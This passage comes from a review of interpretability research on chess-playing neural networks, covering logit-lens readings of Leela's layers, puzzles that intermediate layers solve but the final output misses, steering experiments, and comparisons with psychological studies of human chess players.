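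Some versions of the lens train a small converter for each layer so that the layer's reading matches the final output. Sandmann and colleagues avoid this because the training would hide the disagreements they want to study.

Even when T82 solves a puzzle, good and bad moves can both rise and fall in probability across the layers. In one such puzzle, the solution is a knight sacrifice that leads to mate in two. At the input, before the squares have exchanged any information, queen moves are the most probable. The first few layers favour captures. The sacrifice leads at layers 6 to 8, a check that loses the queen overtakes it at layers 9 and 10, and a rook move leads at layer 12 with 52% probability. The sacrifice then recovers to 49% at layer 13 and reaches 87.5% in the final output.

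### The strength of each layer's policy

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the readings are meaningful by holding a tournament between versions of T82 cut off at different depths. Each pair played 200 standard openings from both sides, and each version always chose the move it gave the highest probability. Another Leela policy network, with a known rating of 2292, set the rating scale.

| Network cut off after | Rating |
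|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 9 | 1,055 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

Strength rises quickly at first, changes little from layer 5 to layer 11, and then more than doubles. The network's ranking of the moves has little in common with its final ranking until about layer 12. The average certainty of the readings stays roughly the same, so the late layers mostly change which moves the network prefers instead of strengthening its existing preferences.

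The steady improvement suggests that the lens picks up real information about the moves. But T82 always runs with all its layers, and it wasn't trained to produce a move from an intermediate layer. A probability of 60% at layer 9 describes a shortened network that the researchers constructed, not a decision that T82 makes and later reverses. A low rating is ambiguous for the same reason. The middle layers may contain little information about which move is best, or the information may be there in a form the policy head can't use yet.

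The readings at layer 13 are the easiest to trust because they leave out only one layer. They also show that the last layer adds almost 600 rating points, so a fault there is unlikely.

### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one whose solution is the top move at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues first found them in a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, of which T82 solves 88.6%. To study them in detail, they searched about 900,000 puzzles with filters like those of the original look-ahead study. They kept a puzzle only if a much weaker network gave the first move a probability below 5% and T82 gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves had been played. They also excluded mates in one.

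These filters yielded 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. In the forgotten set, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, 76.9% begin with a check, and 77.9% begin with a capture. T82 replaces the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3% of cases. Of the solutions, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

In one of these mates in two, Black starts by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table compares this move with another queen capture, which loses, and with the quiet queen move that T82 finally ranks highest.

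| Layer | Qxf1+ (mates) | Qxh2+ (loses) | Qc8 (T82's choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.02% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.06% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Final | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The early layers favour captures in general, and this solution happens to be a capture, so the figure for layer 0 is not evidence of calculation. Layer 12 is more interesting because it separates the capture that mates from the one that loses. The last two layers then discard both.

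In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, T82's value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move T82 chooses. This comparison takes two more forward passes, one for each resulting position, so it shows only that the network detects the win one move later. At the puzzle position, the value head's average forecast is 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the correct move, the average chance of winning rises to 75.6%. In the Qxf1+ puzzle, it rises from 1.4% to 99.8%.

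Sandmann and colleagues show that the two heads are consistent with each other by multiplying each legal move's probability by the value head's winning chance after that move and adding up the results. The total averages 23.0%, close to the direct forecast of 21.6%, and more than half of it comes from the probability that T82 still gives the correct move. Both heads therefore miss the win at the puzzle position. Applying the lens to the value head would be a useful check, since an intermediate layer that has computed a forced win should also forecast one.

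### Look-ahead in forgotten puzzles

T82 might fail these puzzles because its look-ahead breaks down. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main experiments of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten set. They used the original T82 with its game history instead of the retrained copy that Jenner's team and Cruz studied. An altered board doesn't fit the game history that comes with it, so they also ran the patching without a real history and with the retrained copy, and found the same pattern.

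The final output still gives the correct move some probability (median 15.9%), so the researchers could measure whether disrupting the follow-up reduces that probability. Patching the third move's target square had a large effect in the middle and late layers, as it does in solved puzzles. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the puzzles they could test. A puzzle meets the criterion if patching that square does more damage than 95% of the same patches on random squares, so about 5% of puzzles would pass by chance.

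Cutting L12H12's attention weight between the targets of the third and first moves lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In the Qxf1+ puzzle, it reduced the move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. In 61.6% of the puzzles, that one weight mattered more than the head's other 4,095 weights together.

The probe for the third move reached 79% accuracy on the forgotten set, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten set, so part of the gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves.

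Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead operates normally in these positions, although the interventions have somewhat smaller effects than in solved puzzles. They explain the difference by saying that a low-probability move has less log odds to lose. This is only partly convincing, because log odds can fall by any amount from any starting point. The explanation works only if the scores of bad moves have a practical floor. A weaker look-ahead signal would also produce smaller effects, and might help explain why the network doesn't choose the correct move.

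### Lucky hits in earlier layers

A puzzle counts as forgotten if any earlier layer ranks the correct first move highest. With so many layers to check, some of these matches must be accidental. More than three quarters of the solutions are captures, and the early layers favour captures whether or not they work. In another forgotten puzzle, a rook sacrifice on g7 that wins the queen is already the top move at layer 0, which plays at a rating of 609.

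Sandmann and colleagues answer this objection by looking at where the correct move loses its lead. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, it is still ranked first after the attention part of the last layer, so the final MLP must displace it. Since an MLP works on each square separately, the information that counts against the correct move must already be on the relevant squares. But in the other 36.6%, the correct move has already lost its lead, and these puzzles could include many lucky hits.

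The researchers also tested whether the correct move's lead depends on look-ahead, using 2,068 puzzles that met their criterion for look-ahead and in which the correct move ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 weight removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other weights and 5.8% when they cut only the most attended of the others. A similar weight in the next layer, in L13H3, serves as a partial backup, and cutting both raised the figure to 44.4%.

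These controls are good, and the result shows that at least some forgotten solutions depend on information about a later move. Without the requirement that look-ahead be present, the correct move ranks first at layer 13 in 3,781 forgotten puzzles. Cutting both weights removes it from the top in 32.2% of these, or about 1,220 puzzles, which is 14% of the whole forgotten set. The control cuts alone would have removed it in about 320. Sandmann and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the information can take other routes. Still, only a minority of the puzzles directly support the claim that T82 calculated the solution and then dropped it.

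On the 23,601 solved puzzles, the top move at layer 13 is correct in 76.7%, so the last layer corrects about 5,500 of them. It drops the correct move in the 3,781 forgotten puzzles where layer 13 had it. Even on these hard tactical positions, then, the last layer corrects more answers than it loses. It may act as a filter that rejects doubtful sacrifices and checks, most of them rightly. Counting the losing sacrifices that rank first at layer 13 and are then dropped would show how selective this filter is. If T82 drops losing sacrifices much more often than winning ones, forgetting is a side effect of a useful correction.

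### The shift towards safety in late layers

To describe what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues measured which chess concepts each layer's moves tend to favour. They used Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation terms, which earlier researchers had used for probing, but they applied them to moves instead of activations. If a move m changes concept c from c(before) to c(after m), then the preference of layer k is

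Δc(k) = Σ p(m) [c(after m) − c(before)],

where p(m) is the probability the lens gives to m at layer k. A positive value means that the layer's moves tend to improve that concept for the player.

Across 10,000 positions from games between strong computer programs, the early and middle layers lean towards moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The late layers put more weight on keeping the player's own king safe and reducing the opponent's threats.

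This trend fits a safety preference, but better play alone could produce it. The early layers play like beginners, grabbing material and giving pointless checks. Stronger players make fewer such moves and take more care of the king because this is usually correct in games between strong opponents. The measurements also come from ordinary positions, so they are at most indirect evidence about the forgotten puzzles. To show that a safety preference causes the failures, the researchers had to intervene.

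### Steering against the preference for safety

For each concept and layer, Sandmann and colleagues calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations most increases the full network's preference for that concept. They averaged this direction over 10,000 ordinary positions and all 64 squares to get a single vector v of length one. They then changed every square's vector h at that layer to

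h + α·L·v,

where L is the average length of the vectors at that layer and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes against the concept.

The best setting, α = −0.5 at layer 13, pushed against the preference for reducing the opponent's threats and raised the solve rate on the general puzzle set from 88.6% to 92.4%. T82 solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had solved before. On the large forgotten set, which was not used to choose the setting, the same vector recovered 71.7% of the puzzles.

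To avoid reporting a lucky setting, the researchers chose the strength on a random half of the puzzles, measured the solve rate on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits. When they also chose the concept and layer this way, they got a concept related to safety in every split, and in 180 of the 200 it was the opponent's threats at layer 13. Random directions of the same length did much worse. A push half as long as the average activation is a large change, but the small number of new failures suggests that it doesn't damage the network generally.

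It is less clear what the recovered puzzles prove. The same setting recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These rates imply that about 450 of the general set's 1,140 or so failures were forgotten puzzles, so the 519 gains would consist of roughly 280 forgotten puzzles and 240 that no layer had solved. So in nearly half of its successes, the steering can't have uncovered a solution that the lens had found earlier.

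A general push towards aggressive play would explain both kinds of success. Puzzles have sharp answers far more often than ordinary positions do, and 98.3% of the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. We'd expect a higher recovery rate for forgotten puzzles if their solutions were nearly ready, but the rate could also be higher because their correct moves started with higher probabilities and needed less of a push. Comparing forgotten puzzles with never-solved ones that had the same type of solution and the same final probability would separate the two explanations.

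Sandmann and colleagues give two answers, the first of which concerns move types. For each of 31 concepts, they measured how well it distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidate moves in the same position. Concepts that distinguished these moves more clearly tended to work better for steering, but the correlations were moderate, at 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles and 0.37 for the best solve rate. Three of the four safety concepts steered better than this relationship predicted, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation of the other concepts. The fourth, the player's own king safety, steered only slightly better than predicted.

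This makes it unlikely that the steering merely biases the network toward captures. It doesn't fully rule out a broader bias toward forcing play, which the concepts for threats and king attacks may measure better than any single move type. A direct comparison would be to build a steering vector from the combined probability of checks and captures and count how many forgotten puzzles it recovers.

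The second answer is stronger. Steering towards attacks on the enemy king at layer 2 worked almost as well as the best late setting and recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set. In these puzzles, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual path through the intermediate layers. About three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the last layer, which lowered the correct move in only 32% of the puzzles. Early steering mainly changed how the last layer treated the solutions from the middle of the network, rather than improving those solutions.

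The steering results make it plausible that a preference for safety causes many of the forgotten puzzles, but they don't identify the component responsible. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise account of how the network implements this preference, and that Stockfish's terms only approximate what the network represents.

### Whether training asked for the correct move

T82 learned to match the results of a search, so it might drop these solutions because the search would also have favored other moves. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search used in training, with its original settings, on every puzzle and comparing the resulting target with T82's policy.

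On forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits and made it the most visited move in 99.4% of cases. Measured by the cross-entropy that training minimises, layer 13 was closer than the final layer to the search's distribution of visits in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones.

Training would have rewarded the right move, so the fault lies in what the network learned. These exact positions probably never came up in training. Training also minimises the average loss over all positions, so a network of limited size can do well by learning a cautious rule that fails in rare positions. However, the search in this test used T82's own outputs, whereas T82 learned from an earlier model's searches, which may have missed some of these solutions.

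The search can find moves that the policy rates poorly because it also uses the value head. At each step it follows the move with the highest total of

Q(m) + c·P(m)·√(Σ N(k)) / (1 + N(m)),

where Q(m) is the average value found after the move so far, P(m) is the policy's probability, N(m) is the number of visits, and c is a slowly growing factor. A low P(m) delays the first visits to a move. Once the search does visit a winning sacrifice, the value head usually recognises the resulting position as good, and Q(m) draws further visits.

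Sandmann and colleagues measured the delay by running the complete engine with different limits on how many positions it could search. They compared the normal policy with one read from layer 13 and kept the full network's value head in both cases. The table shows how often the engine played the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles.

| Positions searched | Normal policy | Policy from layer 13 |
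|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Even a very small search recovers more than half of the forgotten puzzles, so dropping the correct moves does the complete engine little harm beyond taking some extra time. On the solved puzzles, the normal policy scores 100% with a single position, compared with 76.7% for the layer-13 policy. With eight positions, the layer-13 policy reaches 98.6%.

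The search results support the view that the last layer makes certain winning moves harder to find. They don't show that an earlier layer had calculated those moves, because the search does its own calculation and would also benefit from a lucky guess.

### Comparison with "defensive fixation" in BT4

Sandmann and colleagues applied the lens to several other Leela networks of different sizes and found forgotten puzzles in all of them, but they ran their causal experiments only on T82. Lin and colleagues report something similar in BT4, which prefers capturing a knight to the immediate mate Qxh7. They propose "defensive fixation" as the explanation. The two findings have less in common than their descriptions suggest, so they support each other less than they appear to.

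| | T82 | BT4 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 8,648 puzzles | One |
| Winning move | Starts a line of at least three moves | Mates at once |
| Move chosen instead | Quiet in 68.3% of cases | A capture with check |
| Main intervention | A concept direction added to every square | One pawn feature removed from one square |
| Evidence that an earlier layer favoured the winning move | Logit lens | None reported |

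The proposed causes also differ. For T82, the proposed cause is that the late layers give too much weight to moves that make the player safer. For BT4, it is that the g2 pawn makes the position look safe already.

The logit lens could test whether the two findings are related. Like T82, BT4 normalises its residual stream after each addition, so the version of the lens developed for T82 should work with little change. If Qxh7 leads at an intermediate layer and falls behind at the end, the position is a forgotten puzzle. Researchers could then ablate the pawn feature on g2 and read the layers again. If a preference for safety that acts late causes the drop, the ablation would remove it and leave the earlier readings mostly unchanged. If Qxh7 doesn't lead at any layer in the original position, BT4 had no solution to drop, and its mistake needs a different explanation.

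## How far the comparison with human chess thinking holds

Terms such as "planning" and "defensive fixation" were first used to describe people, and applying them to Leela implies that it resembles a human player in some way. The two can be alike in the information they use, the moves they choose, or the process that leads from the information to the move. Choosing the same moves is weak evidence of a similar process, because many positions have only one good move and any strong player has to find it.

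The network's design also limits the comparison. Every position passes through each layer once, so the network can't spend longer on a hard position or feed a later layer's result back into an earlier layer. A human player can do both, and so can the complete engine with its search.

### What players see at a glance

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. The players then rebuilt the positions from memory. From boards with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others, so his advantage came from knowing the patterns that occur in games. The players put the pieces down in quick bursts, and pieces in the same burst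 tended to defend one another or stand close together. Chase and Simon called these groups chunks. They tested only three people, but later studies confirmed the main result and found a small advantage for masters on random boards too.

In *Perceptual Automaticity in Expert Chess Players* (2001), Eyal Reingold, Neil Charness and colleagues tested whether experts take in several attacks at once. Players saw part of a board with a king and one or two enemy pieces, and had to say as quickly as possible whether the king was in check. Adding a second piece slowed weaker players much more than experts. In another condition, players had to judge one coloured piece and ignore the other. Experts took longer to answer "no" when the other piece was giving check, which suggests that they registered its attack automatically.

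Leela has no equivalent of the memory task, because its input specifies the piece on every square. The attack relations are a better comparison, because T82's piece-movement heads and BT4's coverage features carry information about which pieces attack or guard which squares. Leela therefore resembles human players mainly in the information it uses.

Experts and the network also both process these relations in parallel, but experts learn to do this through practice, while a transformer processes all 64 squares at once even with random weights. Leela's input also supplies some of these relations directly, because it includes some information about which squares the pieces can reach.

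Researchers could test the comparison more closely by adapting Chase and Simon's random boards. They could collect forced mates from real games and from legal but randomly arranged boards, match them for length and number of pieces, and compare how often T82 solves each kind. A large drop on the random boards would suggest that the network depends on familiar patterns, as masters do. The transformer that Lomasov and colleagues studied played much worse in Chess960, which is some evidence of such dependence.

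### How candidate moves arise

The best-known study of how players choose a move is *Thought and Choice in Chess*, which the psychologist Adriaan de Groot published in Dutch in 1946 and in English in 1965. He gave players unfamiliar positions and asked them to think aloud until they chose a move. In one middlegame position, five grandmasters considered about four different first moves on average, and five experts, a level below master, considered between three and four. Across all their lines, the grandmasters mentioned an average of about 35 moves and the experts about 31. The grandmasters generally chose better moves, although they had examined only slightly more.

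Chase and Simon proposed that a familiar pattern brings a plausible move to mind, so a master never thinks of most of the legal moves. Leela's policy head scores every legal move, typically 30 to 40 in a middlegame. The softmax often gives most of the probability to a few of them, so the output resembles a player's short list of candidates, although the network produces it by a different process.

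Human masters and Leela are more alike in how they learn which moves to consider. A master who has spent years analysing positions can draw on some of that work to form an immediate impression of what to play. Leela's policy head, trained on the results of earlier searches, can also suggest moves without repeating the calculation.

In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar studied a language model trained to predict the moves of human games, and found something like early layers proposing candidate moves and later layers choosing between them. They ran the first ten moves of 1,000 games through the model's 12 layers and applied the output stage after each one. Early layers often ranked several plausible moves highly, while the model's final top choice typically emerged in the last three layers.

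But those were opening moves, many of which the model could have learned simply because people play them often. T82's early layers favour captures whether or not they work, while a strong player's first candidate moves are usually much better.

### Returning to a line

De Groot's grandmasters began a line from the position on the board six or seven times on average, but with only about four different first moves, so they must have returned to some of them. In what he called progressive deepening, a player follows a line for a few moves, turns to another, and then returns to extend the first or try a different reply, sometimes using an idea from the line examined in between.

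Evidence from T82 and BT4 suggests that these networks process different moves at the same time, along largely separate pathways. They can't go back and re-examine a move within a forward pass, although readings from successive layers can give the impression that they do. In one puzzle that T82 solved, a knight sacrifice takes the lead, loses it for several layers and then regains it. A person whose preference changed this way would probably have examined the sacrifice again. T82's later layers can add information about the sacrifice, but they can't rerun the computation in the earlier ones.

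Leela's search is much closer to what de Groot observed. It repeatedly returns to promising lines and extends one of them by one position each time.

Leela's search differs from human calculation mainly in scale and in how it uses what it finds. De Groot's players considered a few dozen moves, while the search often examines hundreds of positions or more. A player who discovers a mating pattern after one first move may immediately look for it after another. In Leela's search, finding the pattern in one line changes the visit counts and evaluations along that line but not the policy's probabilities in other lines. The engine's process resembles human thinking mostly when it includes search, whereas the interpretability studies examine the network without it.

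### Depth

The grandmasters' deepest lines in de Groot's position averaged just under seven moves, counting both sides' moves, and the experts' were almost as long. Later studies with a wider range of players found that stronger players look further ahead, but the small gap between de Groot's two groups shows that depth can't explain all of a grandmaster's advantage.

These figures measure something very different from the T82 results, although the two look similar. The evidence for T82 is reasonably good up to the fifth move and very weak for the seventh. De Groot counted the moves that players said aloud in a position with many reasonable continuations. Cruz tested whether patching the square of a later move changed T82's first choice, in puzzles selected for having a clear line of play. People can calculate much further than seven moves when every reply is forced, and T82 may represent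 later moves that patching a single square doesn't reveal.

Researchers could compare players with T82 directly by giving both the same puzzles. The players would think aloud, and the researchers would record the last move each player mentioned before choosing. They could then check whether T82's choice depends on later moves in the puzzles where the players looked furthest ahead. Even a close match would show only that the players and T82 use information about the same moves. A player reaches the fifth move by imagining the first four in order, and no experiment has shown T82 doing that.

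### The opponent's replies

Good players look for the reply that refutes their own idea. In *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing* (2004), Michelle Cowley and Ruth Byrne asked players to think aloud about positions. Masters were more likely than weaker players to find replies that ruined their plans, while weaker players tended to imagine replies that suited their own side.

Leela learned from searches that gave few visits to moves with a strong refutation, so the network can choose the same move as a careful player without comparing the opponent's replies itself. In the look-ahead experiments, probes could predict the opponent's move from T82's activations, but disturbing the activations at that move's square had little effect on the network's choice of first move. The network has some of the same information available as a human player, but there is no evidence yet that it uses a similar process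 to choose a move.

People also choose moves with a particular opponent in mind. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that a player in a drawn position may complicate the game in the hope of a mistake, even if the move is slightly worse against perfect play. They suggest that AlphaZero, because it learned by playing against itself, chooses moves as if the opponent will play as well as possible. The same should be broadly true of Leela. In such positions, a grandmaster and the engine could choose different moves even if they agree on the opponent's best reply, because the grandmaster is hoping the opponent won't find it.

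### Characteristic errors

Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet studied an error that resembles some of the network's failures. They gave players positions with two wins and asked for the quickest. One win was a well-known mating pattern that took the winner five moves, and the other was a less familiar mate that took three. Many strong players found the familiar mate and missed the shorter one. In a control position, a small change to the board made the familiar mate impossible, and players of similar strength could find the shorter one.

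*Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić et al., 2008) estimates that the familiar solution lowered players' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. The strongest players were the least affected. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić et al., 2008) also recorded eye movements. After finding the familiar mate, players said they were looking for something better, but they kept looking at the squares involved in that mate.

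T82 also misses some winning moves, but apparently in a different way. In the forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer ranks the right move first, and later layers replace it, often with a safer one. The players in the experiment never found the better solution. This contrast holds only if the layer readings show that T82 had found the solution, and there is good evidence of that for only some of the puzzles. For the rest, the only clear similarity is that both T82 and the players missed a win.

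BT4's failure to play Qxh7 is no closer to human thinking. The capture it preferred isn't part of a well-known mating pattern, and it's unclear whether that capture wins. Strong players occasionally overlook mates in one. Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, allowed one against the program Deep Fritz in 2006. But these few cases don't show that people and networks overlook mates for the same reason.

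Researchers could also give T82 the two-solution test, but they would need to adjust it because choosing the mate in five is hardly a mistake by the standards of T82's training. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero's training doesn't reward faster wins, and Leela's value head was likewise trained on the result of the game.

The network's score for the shorter mate, relative to a few unrelated moves, would be a better measure than its first choice. If that relative score rose when the familiar mate became impossible, the familiar mate would have been suppressing the shorter one. Researchers could then check whether attention carries less information from the squares of the shorter mate when both mates are available, which would be a counterpart to the players' eye movements.

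### Giving reasons

De Groot's method depends on people being able to say what they are considering. These reports are useful evidence, but they are not always accurate. For example, the players' eye movements did not match their claim to be looking for a better mate.

Leela's network produces move probabilities and a forecast of the result, neither of which is a reason for a move. The search can add a principal variation and a visit count for each move. Researchers wrote the sentences about BT4 guarding h7 or keeping its king safe after interpreting its features. The comparison with a human player is weakest here, because a player who explains a move is also the one who chose it, even if they may be wrong about their own thinking. The researchers' explanation of BT4's move can be wrong even when every feature it mentions affects the choice.

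Players' explanations of their moves and labels for a network's features need similar checks. Researchers can use eye movements to check a player's account of where they were looking, and interventions on the network to check a feature's label. If a player says they chose a move because a bishop guards h7, researchers can remove the bishop and ask them to choose again, just as they can remove it and rerun BT4.

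### AlphaZero's concepts taught to grandmasters

If a superhuman engine uses ideas that people lack, top players might be able to learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this with four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the published version of the 2023 study.

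They started with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of its network, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line that AlphaZero's search chose with inferior lines that it had also examined. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separated the two, by solving

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) at every step t.

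Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the chosen line and of an inferior line, respectively. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most of the entries at zero. Reversing the inequality can find something that the chosen line avoids.

To test whether a direction represented something teachable, the researchers collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities. They used some of these to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in them, and kept the concept if this student improved on the rest. Only 2.4% of the candidates passed. A second filter removed another 27.1%, keeping only concepts that could be reconstructed better from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

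The grandmasters first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new ones. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the lines | After studying the lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
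| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they improved from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three, and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because with about four puzzles per concept, the mixture of gains and losses implies at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice the standard error, so the improvement is unlikely to be pure chance.

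What the grandmasters learned is harder to establish. They may have recognised the concepts, or just become more willing to choose surprising moves after seeing AlphaZero do so. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but think that players of this strength already look for such moves. They had a good control for the student network, which they also trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but none for the grandmasters. Giving some players lines from unrelated concepts before the final test would have separated the two explanations.

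In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. After seeing the line, the grandmaster commented that "9.Bg5 is clever as it provokes h6". Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but the way AlphaZero combined it with a long-term sacrifice was new.

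Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material, sometimes with an exposed king. One grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in one such puzzle before the training but missed the one in another puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people tend to give king safety higher priority. The concept is also evidence that the preference for safe moves in T82's late layers is not a general trait of superhuman play.

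The study shows that some of a superhuman engine's choices follow regularities that very strong players can pick up from a few examples. It doesn't show how much of the engine's knowledge can be learned this way, because the filters removed nearly all the candidate concepts. Since the concepts came from lines chosen by AlphaZero's search, they may reflect the results of calculation as much as anything the network recognises at once. A grandmaster who learns to play AlphaZero's move may also be noticing different features of the board than the network does.

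### Evaluations of equivalent positions

A player who understands a position should judge it the same way after a change to the board that doesn't affect the game. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this idea to find mistakes in engines too strong for any human to correct. If an engine gives two equivalent positions very different evaluations, at least one evaluation must be wrong.

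Four checks tested Leela's evaluations, which run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, normally with a search of 400 positions. The first compared the evaluations before and after the only legal move, and the second did the same for the move Leela recommended. The third swapped the players' positions. The fourth rotated and reflected boards with no pawns and no castling rights, on which direction makes no difference.

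Leela was usually consistent. Its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of the rotated or reflected boards and 0.05% of the forced moves. Swapping the players changed it by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of positions, probably because Leela's input describes the board from the point of view of the player to move. But a few failures were severe. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to give mate. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%.

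For the recommended moves, Fluri and colleagues also varied the amount of search. The first row of the table is for the network with no search beyond the current position.

| Positions searched | Changed by more than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 0.5% | 0.03% | Below 0.01% |

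In about one position in nine, the network's forecast changed by more than 0.25 after its own preferred move. Either the move was a mistake or one of the forecasts was wrong. Search removes most of these contradictions, much as a player corrects a first impression by calculating. The results are similar, but the table doesn't show whether the corrections happen for similar reasons.

Fluri and colleagues tested no human players, but memory experiments suggest that people would sometimes fail the rotation test too. In *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* (1996), Gobet and Simon found that players remembered mirror images of normal positions less well than the normal positions themselves. They concluded that players store patterns of particular pieces on particular squares. A network trained on ordinary games could easily have the same limitation. Asking masters to evaluate the rotated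 boards on which Leela contradicted itself would show whether they fail on the same positions as Leela.

Later work on Stockfish shows that inconsistent evaluations can also come from the search. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated an earlier study in which Stockfish had evaluated equivalent positions differently. They found the same inconsistencies under the original conditions, which limited the search to a depth of only ten moves. After analysing the source code, they concluded that the inconsistencies came from how modern engines explore positions, not from a bug.

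Stockfish searches differently from Leela, so this explanation may not apply to both. Still, it means that an inconsistency in a complete engine doesn't necessarily come from its neural network. These studies show that an engine can be superhuman over whole games and still give evaluations that contradict each other in individual positions. Someone explaining a single move therefore can't assume that the engine evaluated the position correctly just because it is stronger than any human.

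### Skill and depth in a network that imitates people

Litman's head-by-head ablations of the 23-million-parameter Maia-3 also allow a comparison of weak and strong play within one network, because changing the rating input leaves the weights as they are. At each rating from 700 to 2500, in steps of 100, he calculated the average depth of the heads that affected a move's score,

C = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l),

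where l is the layer number and e(l) is the total size of the changes from removing the heads in that layer.

C moved towards the later layers as the rating rose. Among forks that remained Maia-3's first choice at every rating, it increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for pawn, bishop and rook forks. The increase occurred at each of the 18 rating steps. C also increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers for blunders, which became less probable, so growing confidence in good moves doesn't fully explain the trend.

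Litman compares this with *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (2023), in which Bas van Opheusden and colleagues found that people plan further ahead as they gain experience. But they studied a version of four-in-a-row rather than chess, and they used "planning depth" to mean the number of future moves a person considers. A later layer in a network is a later stage of computation, which doesn't necessarily involve a later move.

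Litman's own results for puzzles suggest that the two kinds of depth are different. He measured how much further C moved for the solution than for the best alternative in the same position. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. For sacrifices it was close to zero. If the later layers were mainly used to look further ahead, the shift should have been larger for the longer mates than for mate in one.

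The opposite trend would also have been easy to explain. Litman reports that the Princeton professor Tom Griffiths suggested a stronger player might recognise features such as forks in earlier layers, leaving more layers to use them. The result by itself is therefore weak evidence of a human-like process.

The study provides even less evidence about superhuman engines. Maia-3 imitates people, and more than half of the shift for knight forks occurs between ratings of 700 and 1100, while only about a tenth occurs between 2000 and 2500. The study therefore mainly describes how the network's imitation of beginners differs from its imitation of average players. Researchers could make a similar measurement on versions of one Leela network saved at different stages of training, to see whether its tactical computations continue to move into later layers as it becomes stronger than the best humans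 playing without calculation.
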